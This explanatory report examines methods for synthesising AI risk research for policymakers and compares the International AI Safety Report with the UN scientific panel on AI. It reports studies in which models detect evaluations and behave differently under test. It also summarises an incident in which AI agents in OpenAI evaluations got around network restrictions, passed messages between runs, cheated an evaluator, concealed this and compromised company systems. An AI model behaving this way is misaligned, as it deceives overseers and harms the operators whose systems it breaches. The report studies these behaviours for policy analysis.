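# Synthesizing AI risk research into judgments policymakers can use: what the methods are and whether they work

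## What does it mean to turn AI risk research into a usable judgment?

AI risk research is the study of the harms that artificial intelligence systems cause now or could cause later. It covers deliberate misuse such as fraud and cyberattacks, malfunctions, and wider effects on work and public life. Much of it concerns general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched one bibliographic database for work on language models, the technology behind chatbots, dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 records, of which 18,574 were papers that evaluate a model. Only part of this literature concerns risk, and officials have to find that part among the rest.

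Officials therefore depend on a synthesis, a condensed account of what a body of research shows. An assessment is a synthesis that an appointed expert body writes for governments under a defined review process. Examples are the *International AI Safety Report* (second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and the first report of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Advocates of three families of methods say they can improve such documents. In a systematic review, the reviewers fix the question, the search and the inclusion rules in advance and appraise every study they include. Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures meant to make analysts' reasoning explicit and less prone to bias. Expert elicitation is a formal way to obtain probabilities or ranges from experts and combine them.

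### Summary and judgment

A judgment commits its author to a claim, a probability or a level of confidence that could turn out wrong, while a summary only restates what researchers found. Bengio and colleagues are summarizing when they mention a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and their sentence is correct if they copied the figure correctly. Their claim that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control altogether is a judgment, because a better test or a bad enough event could refute it.

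Some statements sound like judgments but rule out no outcome. Bengio and colleagues, for example, consider it plausible that the pace of AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. This may be a fair account of the uncertainty, but a minister who has to plan for one of the three cases learns little from it. The writers go further elsewhere in the same edition, which includes capability forecasts they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

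Confidence is also different from probability. It describes how good the grounds are for giving an event a particular probability. One can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads but have very little confidence in a 50% estimate for a cyberattack next year.

### Six steps from literature to decision

Take one question: does access to a current AI system make it easier for a novice to build a biological weapon?

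A team first has to find the studies, which appear in journals, in preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and in the documents that developers publish alongside a new model. It then has to appraise each one. An experiment in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without an AI system is better evidence than a model's score on a multiple-choice quiz, and the team must decide how much better. Advocates of systematic review say it helps with both steps. Reviewers write down their search terms beforehand so that others can repeat the search, and they rate the certainty of evidence, meaning how much confidence the body of studies deserves.

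The third step is to weigh the studies against each other. Quiz scores may be high while the laboratory experiment shows little benefit, and the two may concern different models. Systematic reviewers have tools for pooling similar studies. When the evidence is of different kinds, intelligence analysts use structured techniques such as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst scores each piece of evidence against several explanations and favours the one with the least evidence against it.

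The group then estimates how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be. No set of studies contains the probability of a successful attack in the next five years, so people have to estimate it, which is the main argument advocates make for expert elicitation. After that the group must agree on wording. "Likely" can mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another, so some assessment bodies tie such words to stated ranges. The group can use the Delphi method, in which a panel works towards consensus through a series of questionnaires, for both the estimate and the wording.

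Last, an official has to use the result. The three families help least with this step because each procedure ends when the text is finished. Advocates of structured techniques argue, however, that readers can more easily challenge reasoning that is laid out openly.

Mistakes early in this chain affect the later stages. If a developer never published the laboratory experiment, reviewers can rate the remaining studies flawlessly and still end up relying on quiz scores. The experiment can then be considered only if an expert who knows of it takes it into account at the estimation stage. Decisions are also made before the chain is complete. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, while it remained hard to assess how much material barriers still hold novices back.

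### What "improve" can mean

Validation evidence comes from testing whether a method gives better results than doing without it. How informative that evidence is depends on which quality the testers chose to measure. Seven qualities matter for a synthesis.

| Quality | Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The claim is true, or the probability lies close to the outcome | Compare with later events or known answers |
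| Calibration | Events with a stated chance of 20% happen about a fifth of the time | Collect many forecasts and count outcomes |
| Reliability between teams | Teams with the same material reach the same result | Give two teams the same question |
| Coverage | The synthesis includes the relevant evidence | Check it against a fuller list of studies |
| Transparency | An outsider can trace each conclusion to its grounds | Ask an outsider to reconstruct the reasoning |
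| Speed | The answer arrives while it still matters | Count the weeks from question to answer |
| Use by the reader | Officials understand the result and act on it | Test comprehension and follow decisions |

Improving one of these qualities can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Suppose two teams follow a checklist that relies on developers' own test scores. They will probably agree more often, which makes their judgments more reliable but not more accurate, and if the scores are misleading, they will agree on the wrong answer. A wider search improves coverage but takes months, during which new models appear. Documenting every inference may not make an analyst more accurate, but it gives readers some chance of finding errors.

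### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasting researchers usually score probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

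Forecasters get their best expected score, which is the lowest, by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term depends only on how unpredictable the event is. The second is a penalty for misstating the chance, and it is zero when p = q. For an event with a true chance of 10%, the average score is 0.09 for a forecast of 10%, 0.13 for a forecast of 30%, and 0.10 for a forecast of 0%.

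Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose one of ten possible events occurs. Forecaster A gives each event a 10% chance. Forecaster B gives 50% to two of them, including the one that occurs, and 0% to the other eight. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B has a better Brier score (0.05 against 0.09, where lower is better) and is more useful to the reader because B narrowed the ten events to two.

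Scoring forecasts against outcomes has two limits that matter a great deal for AI risk. First, a single outcome is very little evidence of whether a forecast was good, because someone who said 10% and saw the event happen may have been right about the odds. Second, the score hardly separates forecasters who disagree about rare disasters. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100, the error adds only 0.009², or 0.000081, to the expected penalty. That is far too small to reflect how much a tenfold difference in risk would matter to a policymaker.

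### Why AI evidence is hard to condense

Findings about AI go out of date quickly. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that compare language models, many of them medical. When each was published, its newest model had been on the market for a median of 474 days. Among the 2026 publications whose newest model had a known successor, 97% came out after that successor's release. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow roughly fivefold to fifteenfold in 474 days.

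Faster peer review would not fix this. Of the journal articles that appeared after a successor's release and had usable manuscript dates, 80.6% were already outdated when the journal received them. The median model age is 218 days in preprints and 504.5 days in journal articles, so including preprints in a review adds evidence on newer systems but loses the check that peer review provides. Gabashvili cautions that a newer model does not by itself invalidate a finding about an older one. The finding may well still hold, but someone has to judge whether it does, usually without a repeat of the test.

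Many papers leave out information needed for a usable judgment. In the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, only 18.4% of full-text papers gave the date on which the researchers ran their tests, and an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general when the researchers had tested particular models. The median paper covered models well behind the best then available. The size of this gap is less certain than its direction, because Gringras and Salahshoor had to infer most test dates. The median gap was 10.45 points on their capability index across 12,668 papers, but 3.52 points in the 746 that stated a date.

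Developers produce much of the safety evidence on their own products. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, companies largely design the safety tests used to evaluate them, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that economic incentives may bias the information companies collect about their own systems. Outside researchers do study products already in public use. Of the 248 post-release evaluations of social impact catalogued in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 211 came wholly from third parties and 17 wholly from developers. But developers still hold most of the best evidence on new models before release and on models that companies use only internally.

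Another difficulty, which has no close parallel in medicine, is that AI models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest. These results show that models can detect tests, but the evidence on whether they act on that ability is mixed.

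In *SayDo* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others, though the researchers saw no systematic influence on outcomes. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task stating that it belonged to a benchmark, and the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The author calls this result very tentative because it came from a couple of days' work on a single environment. Both results suggest that tests make models look safer than they are. But when Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, all six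 did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation and telling it a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A reviewer therefore cannot mark every test result down by a fixed amount, because even the direction of the error varies.

Finally, AI risk judgments are hard to check because there are few outcomes to compare them with. Bengio and colleagues describe robust empirical evidence for some harms, including those from AI-generated media, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A cardiologist can check a risk estimate against thousands of heart attacks, but the most consequential AI judgments concern events that have never happened, such as a loss of control, so their calibration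 cannot be measured directly.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues build their 2026 edition around this problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to gather and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers have but outsiders lack. They add that commercial incentives and poor coordination between institutions would cause problems even if the evidence were available.

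Researchers disagree about how much evidence to demand before regulating. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence delayed regulation. They propose that regulation should first aim to produce evidence. This partly resolves the dilemma, since a duty to disclose test results is easier to reverse than a ban, but it leaves open what governments should do in the meantime.

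A synthesis that contains a judgment can help an official compare the two errors, though it cannot make the missing evidence arrive sooner. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and is meant to prevent a harm of 20 units. If it is certain to work, it is worth adopting once the harm is more than 5% likely. If it has only an even chance of working, the threshold rises to 10%. The UN panel found that few existing governance instruments come with any measure of their real-world effect. An official who reads only that the harm is "possible" cannot tell whether its likelihood exceeds either threshold.

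## How are AI risk assessments for governments produced today?

Two bodies write the main international assessments of AI for governments. One is the team behind the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a standing group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025. Neither makes policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report team and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the panel. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent groups would be.

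### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures, sets out the rules for the first edition. Under these rules, the chair can choose the writers and has final authority over the scope and content, including the wording. The first edition came out in full in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

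Planning for the second edition ran from February to July 2025. A team of more than 30 people wrote it, led by the chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists commented on early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to a group of senior researchers, an Expert Advisory Panel, and representatives of industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers kept full discretion over the text, including which comments to adopt, so no company or government could veto a sentence. In the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line.

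Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members. The 2026 edition lists China among the nominating countries but not the United States, where several leading developers are based. Members give only technical feedback, and the panel does not endorse any policy.

The 2024 rules also cover disagreement on the advisory panel. The chair and the secretariat first try to reach consensus, and if they fail, the chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and those who still object may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Only the nominated panel has this right, so a writer overruled by the chair has no equivalent. The UK government wrote the procedure for the first edition only and called for a review before any later one, so the 2024 text does not by itself bind the 2026 edition.

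The rules ask the writers to state where experts in general agree and to explain where and why they differ. The January 2025 edition did this for loss of control, in a passage that e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* reproduces. Some experts found such an outcome implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group saw a risk of modest likelihood that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The passage gives the range of opinion, but not how many experts hold each view or what probability "modest" stands for.

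For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This excluded bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered. They argued that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the UN panel and others would deal with the broader concerns. This division of labour is reasonable, but it concentrates the report on the risks with the least evidence, where readers depend most on the writers' judgment and are least able to check it.

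The second change was to use new research to make the scenarios and forecasts more specific. The research came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail to plan for and, unlike a forecast, need not come with a probability or a date. The forecasts are the closest this process comes to formal expert elicitation. But they cover what AI systems will be able to do, so a minister would still need an estimate of how much harm would follow.

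### The UN panel and its first report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports that an open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, and that the Secretary-General then proposed 40 people, no more than two of any nationality, whom the Assembly appointed. Their three-year term began on 12 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records that Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated.

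The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had a short deadline for its *Preliminary Report*, which was meant to inform the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Its members then met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online before the report came out on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue began.

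That schedule left outsiders little time to check the report. In its account of the process, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes discussion and analysis among its members and says the report lays the foundation for wider consultation with external experts. The *International AI Safety Report* had two rounds of outside review before publication.

The two bodies also finalize their reports differently. The UN report has no chair with final authority. It represents, in the panel's words, "a broad consensus among its members", and no member is expected to endorse every point. Because this disclaimer covers the whole document, readers cannot tell a finding that all 40 members accept from one that a dozen doubt. Seeking consensus may also make the findings more cautious.

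The panel is more informative about what it does not know. It names seven areas as examples of where it cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains for whole economies
- the effect of AI on labour markets
- the misuse of chemical and biological technologies by non-state groups
- the environmental cost of AI across its whole life cycle
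- the impacts of the global AI supply chain
- the real-world effectiveness of governance instruments
- the effects of AI on human autonomy and on society as a whole

This may be the most useful page in the report for an official deciding where to spend research money. But it is coarse, because it marks some areas as uncertain and does not rate how certain the other findings are.

One example shows why certainty grades would help. The panel reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects in different institutional settings. Institutions may explain the gap, but differences in the workers' ages, the period or the method could explain it equally well, and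 the panel does not state which workers the Danish figure covers. A systematic reviewer would have to examine those explanations and rate the certainty of the conclusion before presenting it to policymakers.

The assessment of biological weapons is similarly incomplete. The panel finds that AI is progressively lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

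### A brief on an incident two months old

Resolution 79/325 also lets the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issue thematic briefs between annual reports. The first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September 2026. It concerns events from May to July, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions. The agents also exchanged messages between test runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps.

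The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, and wider research. It concluded that greater capability can help misaligned systems, which pursue goals that conflict with human intentions, to find loopholes and conceal their actions. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It was not reassured that people had stopped the activity, because this does not show that they could stop more capable agents.

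The brief appeared about two months after the incident ended, very fast for an intergovernmental body. The panel managed this partly by publishing an "advance unedited version" and promising to post updates at the same address, with earlier versions listed. This is a sensible way to publish on a fast-moving subject, provided officials notice the updates.

The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), is more dramatic than the brief it accompanies. In it, the panel writes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a large claim to base mainly on one incident. The panel also explains that it does not predict a severe loss of control, and that the brief separates what the incident shows from possible future developments. An official who reads only the press release has to work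 out how these messages fit together.

### Which formal methods do the two bodies use?

Both bodies rely mainly on expert drafting and discussion. The table compares how the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's July 2026 report used the three families of method. "None described" means the writers mentioned none in their own accounts of how they worked.

| Element | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
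|---|---|---|
| Search protocol | None described; the 2024 rules ask for high-quality sources, not all of them peer-reviewed | None described |
| Certainty ratings | The 2024 rules ask writers to acknowledge the limits of evidence but set no scale | A list of areas without confident conclusions; no scale described |
| Expert elicitation | Capability forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute | None described |
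| Probability language | The 2024 rules set no scale for words such as "likely" | No scale described |
| Outside review before publication | Two rounds | None described |
| Final decision | The chair | Broad consensus of 40 members |
| Record of dissent | Footnote or appendix, under the 2024 rules | A general disclaimer |

Without a search protocol, readers cannot tell whether the writers rejected a study or never found it. This matters more in AI than in many fields because much of the literature tests models that developers have since replaced, and inclusion rules would show how the writers dealt with those studies. The content can still be right without a protocol, because dozens of specialists know their own fields well and can consider a result from last month that a search might miss.

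The lack of a probability scale affects officials more directly, because they have to guess how likely a warning is to come true. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns in its executive summary that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

### Criticism of the UN panel

Critics have questioned the panel's independence and methods, and both problems begin with the founding resolution. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations article from June 2026, before the panel's first report, Oweke explained that governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on detailed operating principles. The panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore write and administer the rules on conflicts of interest, review and decision-making, whereas a plenary of all member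 states decides such rules in the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity.

Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, sees both advantages and risks in this freedom. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, partly because governments are so involved, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The AI panel can publish every year. Oweke doubts that it can avoid industry influence, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke also notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

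*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), published a week after the report, made a more detailed case. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth) but does not publish the amounts, the conditions or the interests of individual members. It does not explain how it settles the text when members disagree, although its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. It also does not explain why frontier AI and catastrophic risk receive more attention than the harms of systems already in use, an emphasis that Tucker and colleagues observe matches the research agendas of some prominent members. They stress that the missing disclosures are not evidence of capture, but object that readers cannot rule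 it out.

They also accuse the panel of inconsistency. It warns that developers largely design the tests of their own products, but in the critics' view its claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. This criticism is partly fair. The panel's chart of benchmark scores uses data compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation. But the chart plots the best published scores without showing which ones the developers reported themselves, so readers cannot tell how much of the trend depends on the companies' own testing.

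Two of their remedies correspond to formal methods: a published procedure for assessing evidence and handling minority views, and calibrated uncertainty language. They also want records of the panel's deliberations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat. A UN office with its own policy mandate coordinates the secretariat. Dignum has a stake in the subject as a former member of the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

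The UN had answered some of this in advance. It said that members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The panel repeated the last two points in its September press release. They largely resolve Tucker and colleagues' worry that governments might edit the text, as they do in the IPCC. The other worries remain, because the public cannot judge conflicts from disclosures it cannot read, and the UN's answers do not describe how the panel handles disagreement among its members. The question of conflicts became more pressing in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

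Other objections concern framing. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, July 2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI, which describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", leaves out the people who develop and train those systems. Salvaggio traces a shift toward such definitions in official documents since 2019 and fears that policies will repeat the omission. The objection applies more to the definition than to the whole report. Salvaggio grants that the panel elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, and the panel also notes that private firms make many of the key decisions about safeguards and release.

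Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, extended the objection to the thematic brief. They ask why the panel chose this incident first and why it treated the case mainly as a failure of the model's alignment. In their reading, OpenAI's system did what its builders had set it up to do, because the agents had a fixed goal, weak rules and no legitimate way to reach the goal, which made a harmful shortcut the logical route. They would rather governments used liability law against the companies, which does not require settling the dispute over catastrophic risk. They also object to language that attributes motives to software, such as a passage where agents "willingly" make a sacrifice for their group.

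The panel's text weakens part of Tucker and colleagues' argument. In the press release, the panel calls neglect of basic cybersecurity practices the immediate lesson of the incident, and in the brief it discusses civil liability, along with the difficulty of proving causation and defining reasonable care. Their point about emphasis is stronger, because the panel goes on to describe the agents' goals as the graver concern. The choice between the two readings affects policy, because a regulator who sees a security failure will inspect the company's network controls, while one who sees a misaligned goal will ask how the company trains its models. The evidence supports doing both, and the brief would have been more useful if the panel had set out which facts favour each explanation, as an Analysis of Competing Hypotheses requires.

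### How fast a finding ages

Even a careful assessment falls behind quickly. The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) reported that AI agents had become reliable on some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The length of these tasks had therefore at least tripled in a year, which means it doubled in under eight months.

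The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. At that rate, the length they could reliably complete would have grown from half an hour in February 2026 to between 80 minutes and nearly three hours by December. This projection is probably too low, because by December the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than "reliably", but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap between half an hour and a working day.

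An official who planned oversight of AI agents around the February figure would have expected people to check the work about every half hour. The sentence was accurate, and it gave both the current value and the value a year earlier, so a careful reader could work out the trend. Stating the doubling time and the date of the measurement would have kept it useful for longer.

Judgments can also become outdated. In February, Bengio and colleagues held that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control altogether. The OpenAI incident, which began three months later, did not refute them, because people stopped the agents, but an official would want to know whether the writers still held that view with the same confidence. The UN panel's briefs are one way to provide such updates between editions. The panel's next full annual report is due to inform the second Global Dialogue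 in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first.

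## Do systematic review methods make a synthesis more reliable?

The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel describe neither a search protocol nor a scale for rating certainty. Systematic reviews use both. Their methods were developed mainly in medicine, to combine many trials of one treatment, and most tests of those methods are also from medicine.

### The procedure, step by step

Reviewers first publicly register their plan, called a protocol, so readers can check whether they changed the question, the search or the inclusion rules after seeing the results.

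Reviewers then run a fixed string of search terms through several databases, which often returns thousands of records, most of them irrelevant. Two people independently screen each title and abstract, compare their decisions, and do the same with the full text of the remaining papers. The reviewers use a standard form to record who took part in each included study, what the researchers did, what they measured and what they found.

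The reviewers also assess each study's risk of bias. For a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, they check whether the allocation really was random, how many participants dropped out of each group, and whether the researchers reported every outcome they had planned to measure.

If the studies are similar enough, reviewers pool them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. In the common random-effects version, a study with standard error s gets the weight 1/(s² + τ²), where τ² is the estimated variation in the true effect between studies. Suppose one study finds an effect of 10 points with a standard error of 2, and another finds 4 points with a standard error of 4. If the true effect is the same in both (τ² = 0), the pooled estimate is 8.8 with a standard error of 1.8. If τ² is 12, the estimate falls to 7.8 and its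 standard error rises to 3.2. When studies differ too much to average, reviewers write a narrative synthesis, which compares them in words.

Finally, the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome. Most use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Raters then consider five reasons to lower the rating and three to raise it, all listed in the review *Hypertension in older adults in Africa*. The AI examples below are illustrations.

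| Factor | Effect on the rating | What it could look like in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Lowers | A developer tests its own model and leaves out failed runs |
| Inconsistency | Lowers | Similar studies give clashing results that nobody can explain |
| Indirectness | Lowers | Researchers tested an older model, or used quiz scores in place of laboratory work |
| Imprecision | Lowers | The plausible range runs from no effect to a large one |
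| Publication bias | Lowers | Companies keep unfavourable experiments private |
| Large effect | Raises | Harm is many times more common among users than non-users |
| Dose-response | Raises | Harm increases steadily with use |
| Biases that work against the finding | Raises | Known flaws would have hidden the effect, yet it appears |

In *A systematic review of St. John's wort for major depressive disorder*, for example, a rating of "high" means the reviewers think further research is very unlikely to change their confidence in the result. That is a prediction, so other researchers can test it.

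### One screener or two?

The clearest evidence concerns double screening, in which two people screen each abstract. Gartlehner and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, randomly assigned 280 volunteers to screen abstracts from two published reviews. Single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 3%, but pairs also let through more of the irrelevant abstracts (31% against 21%). In a search that returns 2,000 records, 50 of them relevant, one screener would miss about seven relevant studies and a pair would miss one or two, but the pair would have about 200 more irrelevant papers to read in full.

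Rapid reviewers shorten or skip steps to save time, and accept that they may miss some studies. They often use a single screener, which cuts screening time by about 60% according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites an earlier review in which single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range from 0 to 58%.

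A missed study matters only if it would have changed the conclusion, and the evidence on whether this happens is limited and mixed. The same paper describes one test in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six screenings. In another, where software ranked the records by likely relevance, the conclusions did not change. Both tests examined only one shortcut, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison of whole rapid reviews with full ones. Missing a study is riskiest when there are few studies on a question, as is usually the case in AI safety, because one study can then be a large share of the total.

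Double screening clearly improves coverage. But none of these tests compares a systematic review with a good expert's informal summary of the same literature, so they do not show how much more accurate the systematic review's conclusion is.

### Do certainty ratings predict what later studies find?

Two people who use GRADE to rate the quality of the same evidence agree only moderately. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, two reviewers graded 51 outcomes and reached a kappa of 0.44 for the overall rating. They agreed well on consistency (0.84) but barely on precision (0.18). *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) draws a more favourable conclusion, but two people rating independently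 also agreed only moderately in that study, whether they were members of the GRADE working group or students.

The evidence is mixed on whether certainty ratings predict which findings will hold up. Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024), in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, examined 150 reviews by Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research, that were later updated with new data. Of the 29 findings rated high certainty, 27 kept the same direction and statistical significance. Findings with lower ratings changed more often, but the share that stayed the same did not fall steadily with the rating. It was 76% for moderate, 65% for low and 75% for very low.

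Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) reported less encouraging results in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, which tested a US version of GRADE on 160 bodies of evidence. Experts expected at least 86% of high-rated estimates to stay stable, but only 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of "stable". Only 17 of the 160 had a high rating, so a single case moves that share by about six points. Experts expected at most a third of the estimates in the lowest category to stay stable, but 54% did by the strictest definition. The chance that a stable estimate had a better grade than an unstable one was between 56% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

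The two studies suggest that a high GRADE rating gives some indication that a finding will last, but that the three lower ratings are poor guides. This limits GRADE's usefulness for AI risk, where most evidence would get one of the lower ratings. A finding can also last without being true. For example, if AI models behave differently whenever they detect a test, ten more studies of the same kind could confirm a wrong answer.

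### How soon a review goes out of date

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) checked 100 medical reviews for signals that they needed updating, such as a change of at least half in the size of a main effect or new information about harm. The median review went 5.5 years before a signal appeared, but 23% had one within two years and 7% had one when they were published.

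Part of the problem is the delay before publication. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median of eight months between the last search and publication in a sample of 300 reviews from 2009 to 2011. In AI, the studies themselves are also delayed, by a median of 474 days in Gabashvili's sample. Even if a review team found a typical paper on the day it appeared, the newest model in that paper would be almost two years old when the review came out.

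Slow updating is less of a problem in medicine than in AI risk research. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* found that only 43% of the Cochrane reviews from 2010 had been updated by June 2017. Of the 204 updates that pooled a primary outcome, eight changed the conclusion and 111 had no new trials to add to that analysis. Reviewers of AI risk research can't count on conclusions staying this stable, because each new model could change the answer.

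### Living reviews and what Covid-19 showed

The team behind a living review keeps updating it as new studies appear. The Covid-19 pandemic sped up adoption of the method, as *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* notes, because doctors could not wait years for an answer while trials appeared every week.

Trained volunteers can screen studies quickly and accurately, but they may do less well on harder subjects. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, volunteers screened the records for four reviews in about 48 hours each and wrongly rejected only four of the 109 eligible studies. For a later living review, *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, volunteers screened 10,198 records and found 109 of the 123 eligible studies (89%). The reviewers blamed unusually complicated inclusion rules and training with just five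 practice records. A review of AI risk would also need complicated rules, for example about which model versions count and whether a developer's own report is admissible.

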